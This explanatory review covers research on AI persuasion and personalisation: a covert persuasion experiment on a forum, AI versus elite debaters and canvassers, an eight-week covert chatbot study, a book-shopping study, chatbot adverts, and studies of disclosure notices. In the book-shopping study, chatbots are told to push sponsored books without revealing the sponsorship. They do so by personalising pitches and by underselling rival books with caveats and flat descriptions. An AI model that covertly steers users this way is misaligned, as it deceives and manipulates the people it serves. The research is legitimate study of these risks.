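
The personalised replies did almost exactly as well as the generic ones. If the three groups were about the same size, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points in favour of generic replies to 10 points in favour of personalised ones, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain from personalisation. Even the generic replies were partly tailored, because people who post on this forum explain their opinion and their reasons for it, and the model adapted its replies to both.

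The gap between AI and ordinary users is harder to interpret. For every post, the models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best, while many users write a comment in a minute. The researchers also had to leave out posts that users later deleted, which reduced the total from 1,061 to 478. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing reply, the AI success rates would be too high.

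The experiment became controversial because its subjects had not agreed to take part. The researchers justified the secrecy by arguing that paid volunteers who know they are being observed may not behave as they normally would. They read every reply to check for harmful content before posting it, and planned to tell the community afterwards. But telling people later would not give them the chance to refuse, and some had already changed their minds in what they thought was a discussion with another person. A model had also guessed the ethnicity and politics of people in the personalised group from their posting history.

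### AI against debaters and canvassers

A model can be very persuasive without personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved attitudes by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

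The experiments did not vary personalisation. Every model in the attitude experiments used the same strategy of supplying information, so the results can't show whether a profile would have helped. In the earlier British experiments, the effect of using personal data was 0.43 points, about a tenth of the models' lead over the debaters. The two figures come from different studies, but both use a 100-point attitude scale and British participants recruited from the same online platform.

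The researchers then made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. The models' replies fell from an average of 294 words to 55, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Their effect fell by 4.2 points, and they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models could still respond to what people said, though short replies gave them less room to do so. People's ratings of how much they had learned and of the strength of the arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7.

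Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. One is that a person who hears many arguments is more likely to hear one that suits her. If so, a long generic conversation could have much of the same effect as personalisation. In the tram example, a chatbot that covered parking, air quality, noise and compensation would address the shop owner's concern without knowing that she had a shop. This works only if the arguments she doesn't care about don't make the chatbot less persuasive. The experiments did not test this explanation for the effect of more claims against the others.

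The human persuaders could also adapt. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

In a separate experiment, a model competed with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could give away as much of a £1 bonus as they liked. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments on petitions had found that information about an issue did little to get people to act, so here the model explained what a donation would achieve. It again used one strategy for everybody, and the experiment did not compare a personalised version with a generic one.

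Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot

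If the effect of one conversation fades, a chatbot that people use every day might renew it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

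Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. In the British experiments, personal data added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. If attitudes on that scale have a standard deviation of 25, this would be about 0.017 standard deviations, or half the effect of the covert chatbot.

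This experiment did not vary personalisation either. The covert chatbot used each person's existing view to decide which side to argue, but no version argued without that information. The covert and open conversations also differed in how much persuasion people received. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so its effect may have been small because people seldom talked about the policy or because its arguments were weak when they did.

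Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for general-purpose chatbots, which mostly talk about whatever the user raises, but weaker for a campaign that uses AI to text voters. The campaign chooses the subject, although voters can still ignore the messages.

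With long-term use, a chatbot could also build a persuasion profile from far more evidence than the nine or so reminders per customer in Kaptein and van Halteren's trial. But their system could check whether each customer had connected the activity monitor, while a chatbot usually has only the user's next message to go on. A user who says "good point" may be persuaded or just polite, and a chatbot that counted both as success would misjudge what persuades that user.

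The eight-week experiment can't show how much memory adds, because it did not compare a chatbot that remembered its users with one that did not. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot and erasing its notes after every conversation for one group. Both versions could still respond to what people said during a conversation, but only one could use what they had said in earlier ones.

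## Chatbots that recommend and sell

Online shops have usually relied on software to choose products for a customer and on people to write the adverts for those products. A shopping chatbot does both. The model that picks five novels for a reader also writes the description she sees of each, and it can use what she has just said about her tastes.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products. When the researchers told it to promote certain books, 61% of people chose one of them, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. It is less clear how much personalisation contributed. The adverts that OpenAI and Google now show in their assistants also work differently from the experimental chatbot.

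### From a request to a sales pitch

Salvi and colleagues built a chatbot in which a model turns a reader's request into a query and sends it to a catalogue of 5,495 e-books. If a reader says she has had a tiring month and wants a mystery set somewhere cold, the model might search for "atmospheric mystery novel set in winter".

The catalogue search compares meanings rather than exact words. A second model converts each book's title, authors, genres and description into a list of numbers, and converts the query in the same way. Software then scores every book by its cosine similarity to the query:

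similarity = (q · b) / (|q| |b|)

Here q is the query's list, b is the book's list, and |q| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. If the first number measured crime and the second measured winter, the query might be (2, 2). A thriller set in Alaska with the numbers (3, 3) would score 1, the highest possible score, while a detective story set in Sicily with the numbers (4, 0) would score 0.71. Real lists contain many more numbers, which have no such labels.

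The search returns the five highest-scoring books. In the experiment, the software also marked one of them as sponsored. The chatbot showed all five in a row, and the reader could swipe through them, click on one to choose it, or ask for something else.

So far, the chatbot has only personalised the item, but it can also personalise the argument when it describes the books. If the Alaskan thriller is the sponsored one, the chatbot might call it a gripping escape and just what she needs after the month she has had. It might call a Norwegian mystery from the same row a police procedural that takes a while to get going. The reader can't easily check either description, because she hasn't read the books.

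### The book-shopping experiments

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book, which they expected to receive afterwards. There were five groups of about 400 people:

- **Search:** people typed queries into a search page, where two sponsored books came first in every ten results.
- **Placement:** a chatbot put the sponsored book first in the row but showed the catalogue's own descriptions.
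- **Persuasion:** the chatbot wrote the descriptions, with instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot had the same aim, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared on them.
- **Subtle persuasion:** the chatbot also had to avoid raising suspicion.

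Each person in the four chatbot groups talked with one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book (95% confidence interval) | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% | 33% | −1.2 points |
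| Placement | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% | 30% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% | 38% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% | 39% | −5.0 points |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% | 38% | about −5 points |

One in five of the books shown was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page did so only slightly more often. Replacing the page with a chatbot that put sponsored books first raised the rate by 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised it by another 34.4 points, so persuasion mattered far more than the conversational format. The five models did not differ significantly within any group.

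The software picked the sponsored books at random from the search results, so on average they suited readers no better than the other books. Better matching therefore can't explain the large effect, though it explains much of what recommender systems add on Netflix and Alibaba.

However, the effect was measured under conditions that favoured persuasion. The researchers' instructions told the chatbot that participants had consented to being deceived, which a real shop could not truthfully say. A model might promote products less aggressively without that assurance. The books were also free to the participants, so they had less reason to be careful than people spending their own money.

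### Why a label made little difference

The label and the warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. Adjusted for the number of comparisons in the study, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The labels may therefore have had a moderate effect, but they clearly did not bring the share back down to its level with the search page. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, so a difference between the people who signed up could have hidden or exaggerated a small effect.

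The chatbot's descriptions were almost the same with and without labels, and the chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant. A label also applies only to the sponsored book, so the reader learns that somebody has paid to promote the Alaskan thriller, but not that the chatbot has undersold the Norwegian mystery beside it.

To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

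In the persuasion group, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. In the search group, 24% of the books named were sponsored, which is close to guessing. Dividing the search group's detection score by that 24% implies that about 12% of its members reported bias. Some people apparently report bias whatever they see, so perhaps one person in ten reported it because of the sales pitch.

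The score of 35.1% in the labelled group is harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging whether the chatbot was biased. But someone who noticed every label might also have said the chatbot was unbiased, because it had been open about what it was promoting. Asking people which books carried a label would have shown how many saw the labels.

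Subtle persuasion was harder to notice and less effective. Only 14.6% of people reported bias, and the share choosing a sponsored book was 20.5 points lower than in the persuasion group, though still 13.8 points higher than with placement alone. A company that wanted to avoid complaints could therefore accept a smaller effect so that fewer people notice.

### A book or a dollar

After people chose a book, Salvi and colleagues let them keep it or take $1 instead, to test whether they valued the books the chatbot had steered them towards. The share who kept their book did not differ significantly between the five groups, and the researchers conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction.

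The result is evidence against the idea that people gave in to the chatbot and immediately regretted it. If people who chose sponsored books were as likely to keep them as everyone else in their group was to keep theirs, about 23% of the persuasion group kept a sponsored book, compared with about 7% of the search group.

But keeping the book is a weak sign of conviction. The average price in the catalogue was $7.40, yet more than three in five people in every group preferred $1 to the book they had just picked. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. Most participants evidently didn't care much about their book, and people with weak preferences should be easier to steer, so someone choosing a laptop or a pension may resist more.

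The cash offer also can't show whether the chatbot led people to a worse book. A reader may value the Alaskan thriller at $2 and keep it, even though she would have valued the Norwegian mystery at $5. The researchers could have tested this by letting people exchange their book for one of the others after reading neutral descriptions of all five. In the final survey, chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search users, but no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

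The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the dollar again. In the persuasion group, the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points, equivalent to about one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. In the search group, which had the same chance to reconsider, the share fell by only 1.2 points, so a second chance alone doesn't seem to explain the larger fall. Salvi and colleagues attribute it to reactance, the resistance people feel when they believe someone is trying to steer their choice.

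The fall was almost as large in the labelled group, whose members already knew that the chatbot was promoting some books. They may have reacted as much to the researchers' description of the study as to the sponsorship, because being told that an experiment was about manipulation by AI could make a purchase seem less attractive.

### What personalisation contributed

The models often personalised their sales pitches using what people said in the conversation, although Salvi and colleagues had neither told them to do so nor given them a profile of the reader. The researchers counted a description as personalised if it explicitly connected the book to the reader's stated preferences, reading history or tastes.

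Two researchers listed 11 tactics, six for making a book more appealing and five for making it less so. Three newer models checked every description for each tactic, which counted as present only if all three detected it. In the persuasion group, personalisation appeared 65 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 points more often, and appeals to a book's popularity 33 points more often. Claims that were false according to the catalogue data were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

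The chatbot also described unsponsored books less favourably. It was 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to them, and 42 points more likely to give them flat, minimal descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Salvi and colleagues then estimated how strongly each tactic was associated with choosing a sponsored book, holding the other tactics constant. The estimates in the third column compare conversations where the chatbot used a tactic on only the sponsored books or only the others with conversations where it treated all the books alike. The last column scales these estimates down to the average difference in how the chatbot treated the two sets of books in the persuasion group.

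| Tactic | Average difference in use | Association with choosing a sponsored book (95% confidence interval) | Association at the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats about the other books | 55 points | 20.9 points (10.9 to 31.0) | 11.5 points |
| Flat descriptions of the other books | 42 points | 18.9 points (7.7 to 30.0) | 7.9 points |
| Personalised descriptions of the sponsored book | 65 points | 11.8 points (3.8 to 19.8) | 7.7 points |

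Of the six positive tactics, only personalisation had a significant association. Superlatives had none, probably because the chatbot used them for almost every sponsored book, which left little variation to study. The two ways of underselling other books had stronger associations than personalisation, but the intervals overlap enough that the true order could be different.

Underselling the alternatives can be as effective as promoting the sponsored product. Suppose people choose among five books in proportion to each book's appeal, and all five start with an appeal of 1, so each wins 20% of the choices. Doubling the sponsored book's appeal raises its share to 2/6, or 33%. Halving the appeal of the other four also raises its share to 1/3. A chatbot can undersell the other four to every reader without knowing anything about that reader.

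If the associations were causal, personalisation would explain about 8 of the 34 points that separate the persuasion and placement groups. But the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbot's instructions, and the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each conversation. A pitch is easier to personalise when the book already suits the reader. If a reader asks for a mystery set somewhere cold, the chatbot can truthfully write that an Alaskan thriller fits the request, but the reader may have chosen that book whatever the chatbot wrote.

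This alone could produce an association as large as the one in the study. Suppose personalisation has no effect, and the sponsored book fits the request well in 50 of 100 conversations. When the book fits, the chatbot personalises 90% of the time and 70% of readers choose the book. When it doesn't fit, the chatbot personalises 40% of the time and 50% choose it.

| | Conversations | Readers who choose the sponsored book | Share |
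|---|---|---|---|
| With a personalised description | 65 | 41.5 | 64% |
| Without one | 35 | 18.5 | 53% |

The 11-point gap comes entirely from how well the book fits the reader. Differences between readers could produce a similar gap. Someone who chats at length about her favourite authors gives the chatbot more information, and she may also be more inclined to trust it.

In the group with subtle persuasion, the difference in personalisation fell from 65 to 33 points and fewer people chose a sponsored book. But the difference in flat descriptions also fell, from 42 points to 8, at least partly because the researchers had told the chatbot to keep all the descriptions similar in length. Because several tactics changed at once, the drop in sponsored choices can't be attributed to any one of them.

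A better test would give two chatbots the same instruction to sell a sponsored book but let only one mention the reader's tastes. The other would praise the book just as warmly, in terms that could appeal to anyone.

### If the sponsored book suits the reader

Real advertisers would want to match their books to readers. A publisher of winter mysteries, for example, would pay to reach someone who had just asked for one. Salvi and colleagues think that combining persuasion with such matching could have an even stronger effect. Their experiment can't test this because it assigned sponsorship at random, deliberately weakening the link between the sponsored books and the reader's tastes. Some link remained, since the sponsored books were still among the five closest to the reader's request.

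Better matching would almost certainly increase the share of people who choose the sponsored product, but not necessarily the share whom the chatbot persuades, because more people would have chosen that product anyway. In the experiment, the chatbot's sales pitch multiplied the odds of choosing a sponsored book by about 4.3 compared with placement. If the same factor applied to other products, the results would be as follows.

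| Share who would choose the product without a sales pitch | Share with a sales pitch | Added by the sales pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 13 points |
| 27% (as in the experiment) | 61% | 34 points |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points |
| 70% | 91% | 21 points |

These figures are based on the assumption that persuasion works equally well whether or not the book suits the reader, which nobody has tested here. A personalised argument might be more convincing when it is true, and then the gain from matching would be larger. Good matching would also reduce the harm to the reader, who would lose little if the chatbot steered her towards a book she would have liked as much as any other.

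### How ChatGPT chooses adverts

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced them for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. The higher figure is extrapolated from a peak in shopping, so it is a poor forecast of a full year's revenue.

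Adverts in ChatGPT normally appear below an answer. Someone looking for recipes may see one for a meal kit. OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that the system considers the current conversation, each advert's content, and the advertiser's targeting choices and bid. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model uses several turns of conversation to interpret what the user wants, and also runs the ad auctions.

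If a user has turned personalisation on, the system can also draw on past chats, ChatGPT's memory and the adverts the user has hidden or clicked. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy in March might then see an advert for a different meal kit in June, unless the system treats the allergy as too sensitive to use. With personalisation off, the system still uses the current conversation, so the adverts remain partly personalised.

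By contrast, the news report *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) states that the adverts depend on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. The discrepancy may reflect differences between countries, because OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published the same day as that report, said that the use of a person's wider history depended on their country and settings.

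All of this personalises which item people see. OpenAI says that it runs adverts on separate systems from the chat model, that adverts do not influence the model's answers, and that advertisers can't see people's conversations. It also labels the adverts and keeps them away from conversations about health or politics.

If the separation works as OpenAI describes, these adverts are closer to the experiment's placement group than to its persuasion group. Sponsorship would not lead the model that writes the answer to praise the meal kit or play down its rivals, so the 61% does not apply to them. They also differ from the placement group, because OpenAI selects adverts for relevance instead of at random.

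Researchers could test whether ChatGPT keeps adverts separate from its answers by asking it the same shopping questions from many accounts, some with adverts and some without. If adverts influenced the answers, advertised products would appear more often, or be described more favourably, in the accounts with adverts. OpenAI has reported that few people dismiss the adverts and that its measures of trust have not fallen. These findings can't replace such a test, because people in the book experiment were also satisfied with a chatbot whose bias most of them did not notice.

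Even if adverts have no influence on a chatbot's answers, an answer can help to sell the product advertised below it. For example, ChatGPT might advise a tired parent to try meal kits, and she would then see an advert for one just after reading reasons to buy it. The advertiser would benefit from advice it had not written or paid for.

It is also unclear how many sales the adverts add. OpenAI gives the example of an online retailer whose sales from its campaigns were three times what it spent on them. Some of those customers might have bought from the retailer anyway, especially if they had just asked ChatGPT about its products. OpenAI decides who sees each advert, so a comparison between two adverts could have the same problem as the Facebook experiments on personality. To measure the added sales, OpenAI would have to withhold a retailer's adverts from a random group of people who would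 otherwise have seen them.

### Google's adverts and sponsored agents

Google has taken a similar approach in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended adverts there to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, and promised to label them clearly. In the United States, Google also began to show adverts after follow-up questions, when the conversation has revealed more about what the person wants. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation on 6 November in which sponsored phones and phone cases appeared after two different turns.

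A customer's later questions to a chatbot can be a much better guide to what she will buy than her first. Anyone might ask "Which phone is best?", but a customer who goes on to ask about cameras, battery life and cases has revealed much of what she wants. Advertisers can't tell how much this extra detail improves their results, because Google does not report results separately for each turn of the conversation. They also can't opt out of these ad placements in the United States.

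Google is also preparing to bring adverts to its Gemini assistant. It plans to use conversations to identify when someone might want to buy something, according to Adegbola's *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (7 December 2026).

OpenAI is also testing a format that is closer to the chatbot in the book experiment. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how a user who clicks on an advert can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The user can explain what matters to them and ask questions before following a link to the business's website. OpenAI began testing these agents with selected American advertisers in September 2026. It labels the conversations and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers.

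A sponsored agent can personalise its argument throughout the conversation, and OpenAI's promise that advertising doesn't influence answers covers only ChatGPT itself. The user has at least chosen to talk to a seller, unlike participants in the persuasion group. An agent for one meal-kit company also has less opportunity to understate the merits of rival products than a shop's own chatbot, which has to describe competing products. The shop may earn more from some of those products than from others.

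## When people notice the personalisation

A shop can rearrange its home page for a customer without her noticing. If it sends her an email with her name in the subject line, she can see that it has used information about her. She may read on because the message seems meant for her, or she may wonder what else the shop knows. Some people resist because they feel they are being steered, a response called reactance. Others worry about their privacy, which can put them off even if they don't feel pushed.

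### Names in emails

A customer's name contains no information about a product, so adding it to an email tests the effect of visible personalisation almost in isolation. Navdeep Sahni, Christian Wheeler and Pradeep Chintagunta ran such tests with an online test-preparation company, the South American marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University, and published them in 2018. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*, adding recipients' names to the test-preparation company's subject lines raised the share of people who opened the emails from about 9% to about 11%. Sales leads rose by about 30%, and 17% fewer people unsubscribed.

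Most of the extra leads came from the extra openings. If 20% more people open an email and leads rise by 30%, leads per opened email rise by only about 8% (1.30/1.20 = 1.08). The name also seems to have made people pay more attention to the offer. The company gave some recipients a discount, which increased leads only when the email was personalised.

Details other than a name can have a similar effect. The *Web Appendix to “Personalization in Email Marketing”* (2017) describes an experiment with 99,341 emails advertising courses, about half of which mentioned the recipient's employer once in the text. This doubled the share of emails that produced a lead, from 0.11% to 0.22%, and slightly reduced the share of people who unsubscribed. All the emails went to work addresses, so mentioning the employer revealed nothing new to recipients about what the company knew.

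Names have not helped in every mailing. Adding first names to the subject line of an alumni club's German-language emails to university students did not increase openings. A start-up that addressed local politicians by title and surname got about 12% more openings, but no clear increase in clicks. In a trial with 82,000 addresses on a Planned Parenthood contact list, personalised subject lines had little effect on openings. Sahni's emails date from 2014, and first names may have come to attract less attention as more companies used them.

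Personal greetings can even put customers off. Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012) describes research on more than 10 million email adverts that a website sent to over 600,000 customers. Customers responded well when the company used their data to choose products, but badly when it greeted them personally, especially if they did not know the company. Unlike a well-chosen product, a greeting is of little use to the customer and mainly shows her that the company has her name.

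### A reason for using the detail

Personal details are less likely to annoy people when they clearly relate to the offer. Tiffany Barnett White and colleagues tested this with marketing emails in *Getting too personal* (2008). They surveyed undergraduates about emails that ranged from mentioning only a name and home town to mentioning tastes in reading or cooking, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates*.

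Highly personalised emails made people less willing to click when the company did not explain how the offer fitted them. This happened mainly among people who saw little use for the service. For example, a student might accept an email that mentions her love of cooking if it offers her a discount on kitchen knives. But if the email mentions cooking to sell her a phone contract, she learns that the company has been studying her and gets nothing useful in return.

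The students had supplied the information voluntarily, so secret data collection can't explain their reaction. But they only reported what they would do, and people pay more attention to an email in a survey than to one in a crowded inbox. The study is therefore better evidence that unexplained details can annoy people than of how many sales a company loses by using them.

A company can also draw attention to a detail that is wrong. Donation appeals personalised with details that did not fit the reader raised less money than generic ones, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* suggests that readers felt the message was meant for someone else.

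An AI assistant can mention a person's details throughout its advice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) tested the effect of this on 407 people, using a fictional scenario they had no prior knowledge of or opinions about. The assistant argued against expert recommendations. Some versions framed the advice in terms of the person's interests and background, and some used a warm tone. The neutral version, which did neither, was the most persuasive.

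This comparison with a generic alternative is useful, but it doesn't prove that people noticed the personal framing and resisted it. The framing may have seemed irrelevant, or may have taken up space that the neutral assistant used for better arguments. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but neither personal framing nor warmth affected persuasion by changing trust.

### Where the data came from

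People also care how a company obtained their information. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) compares this with the rules people follow among friends. Someone may tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight, but object if one of them tells the other. She may also object if a friend guesses it, even correctly. Similarly, people found it less acceptable for a company to use information from other websites than from its own. They also found it less acceptable for a company to infer facts about them than to use what they had told it.

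In each of two experiments, everyone saw the same advert for an online shop, and only the explanation beside it varied. People then rated, on a seven-point scale, how interested they were in visiting the shop and buying from it.

| Explanation beside the advert | Bookshop (449 people) | Art gallery (348 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.96 |
| More acceptable: clicks on the same site (bookshop) or details the person had stated (gallery) | 3.56 | 3.10 |
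| Less acceptable: clicks on another site (bookshop) or details the company had inferred (gallery) | 2.83 | 2.52 |

The less acceptable explanations reduced interest by about 0.6 standard deviations for the bookshop and 0.3 for the gallery, compared with no explanation. The more acceptable ones made no significant difference. The advert was identical, so differences in targeting can't explain these results. But the explanations were much more prominent than they usually are online, where people often have to click an icon to find them.

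Kim and colleagues also tested explanations on two real websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. On the first, with 9,079 users, they changed the heading above a list of personalised products from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The chance of clicking on a product rose from 9% to 10%, and spending on the recommended products also rose. On the second site, with 1,862 users, they changed the heading to explain that the recommendations were based on information people had shared with the company. The chance of clicking rose from 8% to 12%, but spending did not change significantly.

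The lists were personalised under both headings, so the extra clicks came from telling people about the personalisation. Kim and colleagues suggest that an acceptable explanation helps when people already trust the site, but they did not compare trusted with distrusted sites in the field. People may also have clicked because the new heading made them think the products would suit them.

In *Unraveling the personalization paradox*, Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when an advert itself makes people realise that a company has collected their data. They first ran real adverts on Facebook for a financial services company and a dog food brand.

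| Type of advert | Clicks per 100,000 views, financial services | Clicks per 100,000 views, dog food |
|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 17 | 47 |
| Aimed at people who liked the subject | 77 | 64 |
| Also reflected their age, gender and location | 32 | 33 |

The difference between the first two rows mainly reflects a better choice of audience. The fall in the third row is more relevant because it appeared when the adverts' content reflected personal details. But Facebook's software may have shown the versions to different kinds of people, a problem critics also raised about the personality experiments. It is also unclear from the figures whether people objected to the data collection or just found the wording odd.

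In a follow-up experiment, 120 people read a news article saying either that Facebook users knew the company used their data for adverts or that they did not. They then imagined sending a friend a Facebook message about car loans and seeing an advert either loosely or closely related to it.

When the article described open data collection, the closely related advert raised people's willingness to click from 2.67 to 4.38 on a seven-point scale. Willingness rose only from 2.94 to 3.16 among people who read about hidden collection, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading about hidden collection therefore cancelled the benefit of personalisation but did not make the personalised advert worse than the less personalised one. People who read about hidden collection also felt more vulnerable when they saw the closely related advert.

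Aguirre and colleagues then compared Facebook with the news site CNN, which participants trusted slightly more. When data collection was hidden, personalisation significantly raised willingness to click on CNN but not on Facebook. However, the overall test for a difference between the sites was not significant, so this is weak evidence that trust solves the problem.

The findings suggest how people might react to a chatbot with a memory. A user who mentions her nut allergy while asking for recipes will probably expect the chatbot to take it into account. She may be less comfortable if a sponsored agent brings up the allergy three months later, or if a chatbot infers from her writing that she is anxious and uses this to sell her insurance. A chatbot can avoid such reactions by adapting its argument without mentioning the information it used, which is one reason public annoyance is an unreliable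 safeguard.

### A feeling of control

People may accept personalisation more readily when they feel in control of their data, even if adverts use that data as before. *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2014) reports evidence of this that was found by accident. In 2010, a charity that helps girls in East Africa go to school was testing Facebook adverts aimed at graduates of certain colleges and fans of certain celebrities. Some adverts named the college or celebrity, while others showed the same groups a generic text.

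Partway through the test, Facebook responded to heavy criticism by simplifying its privacy settings and giving users more control over who saw their information. It did not change how advertisers could use the data. Before the change, the personalised adverts did slightly worse than the generic ones. Afterwards, the number of clicks per view almost doubled for the personalised adverts, while the results for the generic ones hardly changed.

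The improvement was greater when the adverts mentioned less common interests. An advert that mentioned an obscure writer could make a user feel watched, whereas one that mentioned Oprah Winfrey revealed little about the user because millions of people liked her. This supports Tucker's explanation that people had been worried about their privacy and the new settings reassured them.

Facebook did not introduce the settings at random, so other events at the time may have contributed. Press coverage of its privacy problems had been intense before the change, and personalised adverts might have recovered anyway as the coverage faded. Tucker's results held up when she allowed for the amount of coverage and when she looked at a shorter period. The adverts reached 1.2 million people but received only 1,995 clicks.

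Better privacy settings gave users real control over who could see their profiles, but also made them more responsive to adverts based on those profiles. This is awkward for regulators, because a measure that protects people's privacy can also make personalised persuasion more effective.

### What telling people can achieve

A company can tell someone that a message is an advert, which reveals a commercial motive. It can say that it personalised the message, which reveals that other people may be seeing something different. It can also say which data it used, which lets them judge whether the company should have had that information.

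Knowing where a message comes from often has little effect on whether it persuades. In the book-shopping experiment, labelling books as sponsored did not significantly reduce how often people chose them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for political arguments. In that study, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and telling people that an AI model or a human expert had written them made no significant difference. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

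In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested warnings on political adverts tailored to people's personalities. The tailored adverts kept an advantage despite the warnings. If an advert for a tram line appeals to an extravert because it promises a livelier town centre, she still has that reason to support the line after learning that the advert was targeted at her.

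People can learn to recognise targeting for themselves. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* found that people were up to 26 percentage points better at identifying adverts aimed at them after completing a short questionnaire about one of their own personality traits. But the experiments with warnings suggest that recognising a tailored advert is not enough to resist it. Training might help more if it also taught people to ask what the advert leaves out.

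Notices about data use have larger effects, but they can increase or reduce people's interest. They reduced interest in the bookshop when they revealed tracking across websites, and in the art gallery when they revealed that the company had inferred details about people. They increased clicks on the loyalty sites when they revealed something people already accepted. Aguirre and colleagues found a similar pattern with an icon that linked to information about data use and a way to opt out. Among people who had read about hidden data collection, willingness to click was 2.96 without the icon and 3.77 with it, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The icon may have reassured people who never read the information it linked to.

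A legal requirement to tell people about tracking can also lose its effect over time. In January 2013, the Netherlands began enforcing a law that made websites ask visitors for permission to use cookies, the small files that help companies track them. Clicks on one financial company's personalised adverts immediately fell by 11%, but recovered after about nine weeks and then rose above their earlier level. Aguirre and colleagues think people came to appreciate the openness, but people may also have stopped reading the notices. There was no comparison campaign without the law, so the adverts may have done better later in the year for other reasons.

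Unless the law requires otherwise, companies choose which notices to display prominently. A company has a reason to advertise that it uses only customers' purchases from its own shop, but if it buys data from elsewhere, it has a reason to hide the explanation behind an icon. If only 5% of people open the explanation, it would remove only a twentieth of personalisation's effect even if everyone who read it became immune.

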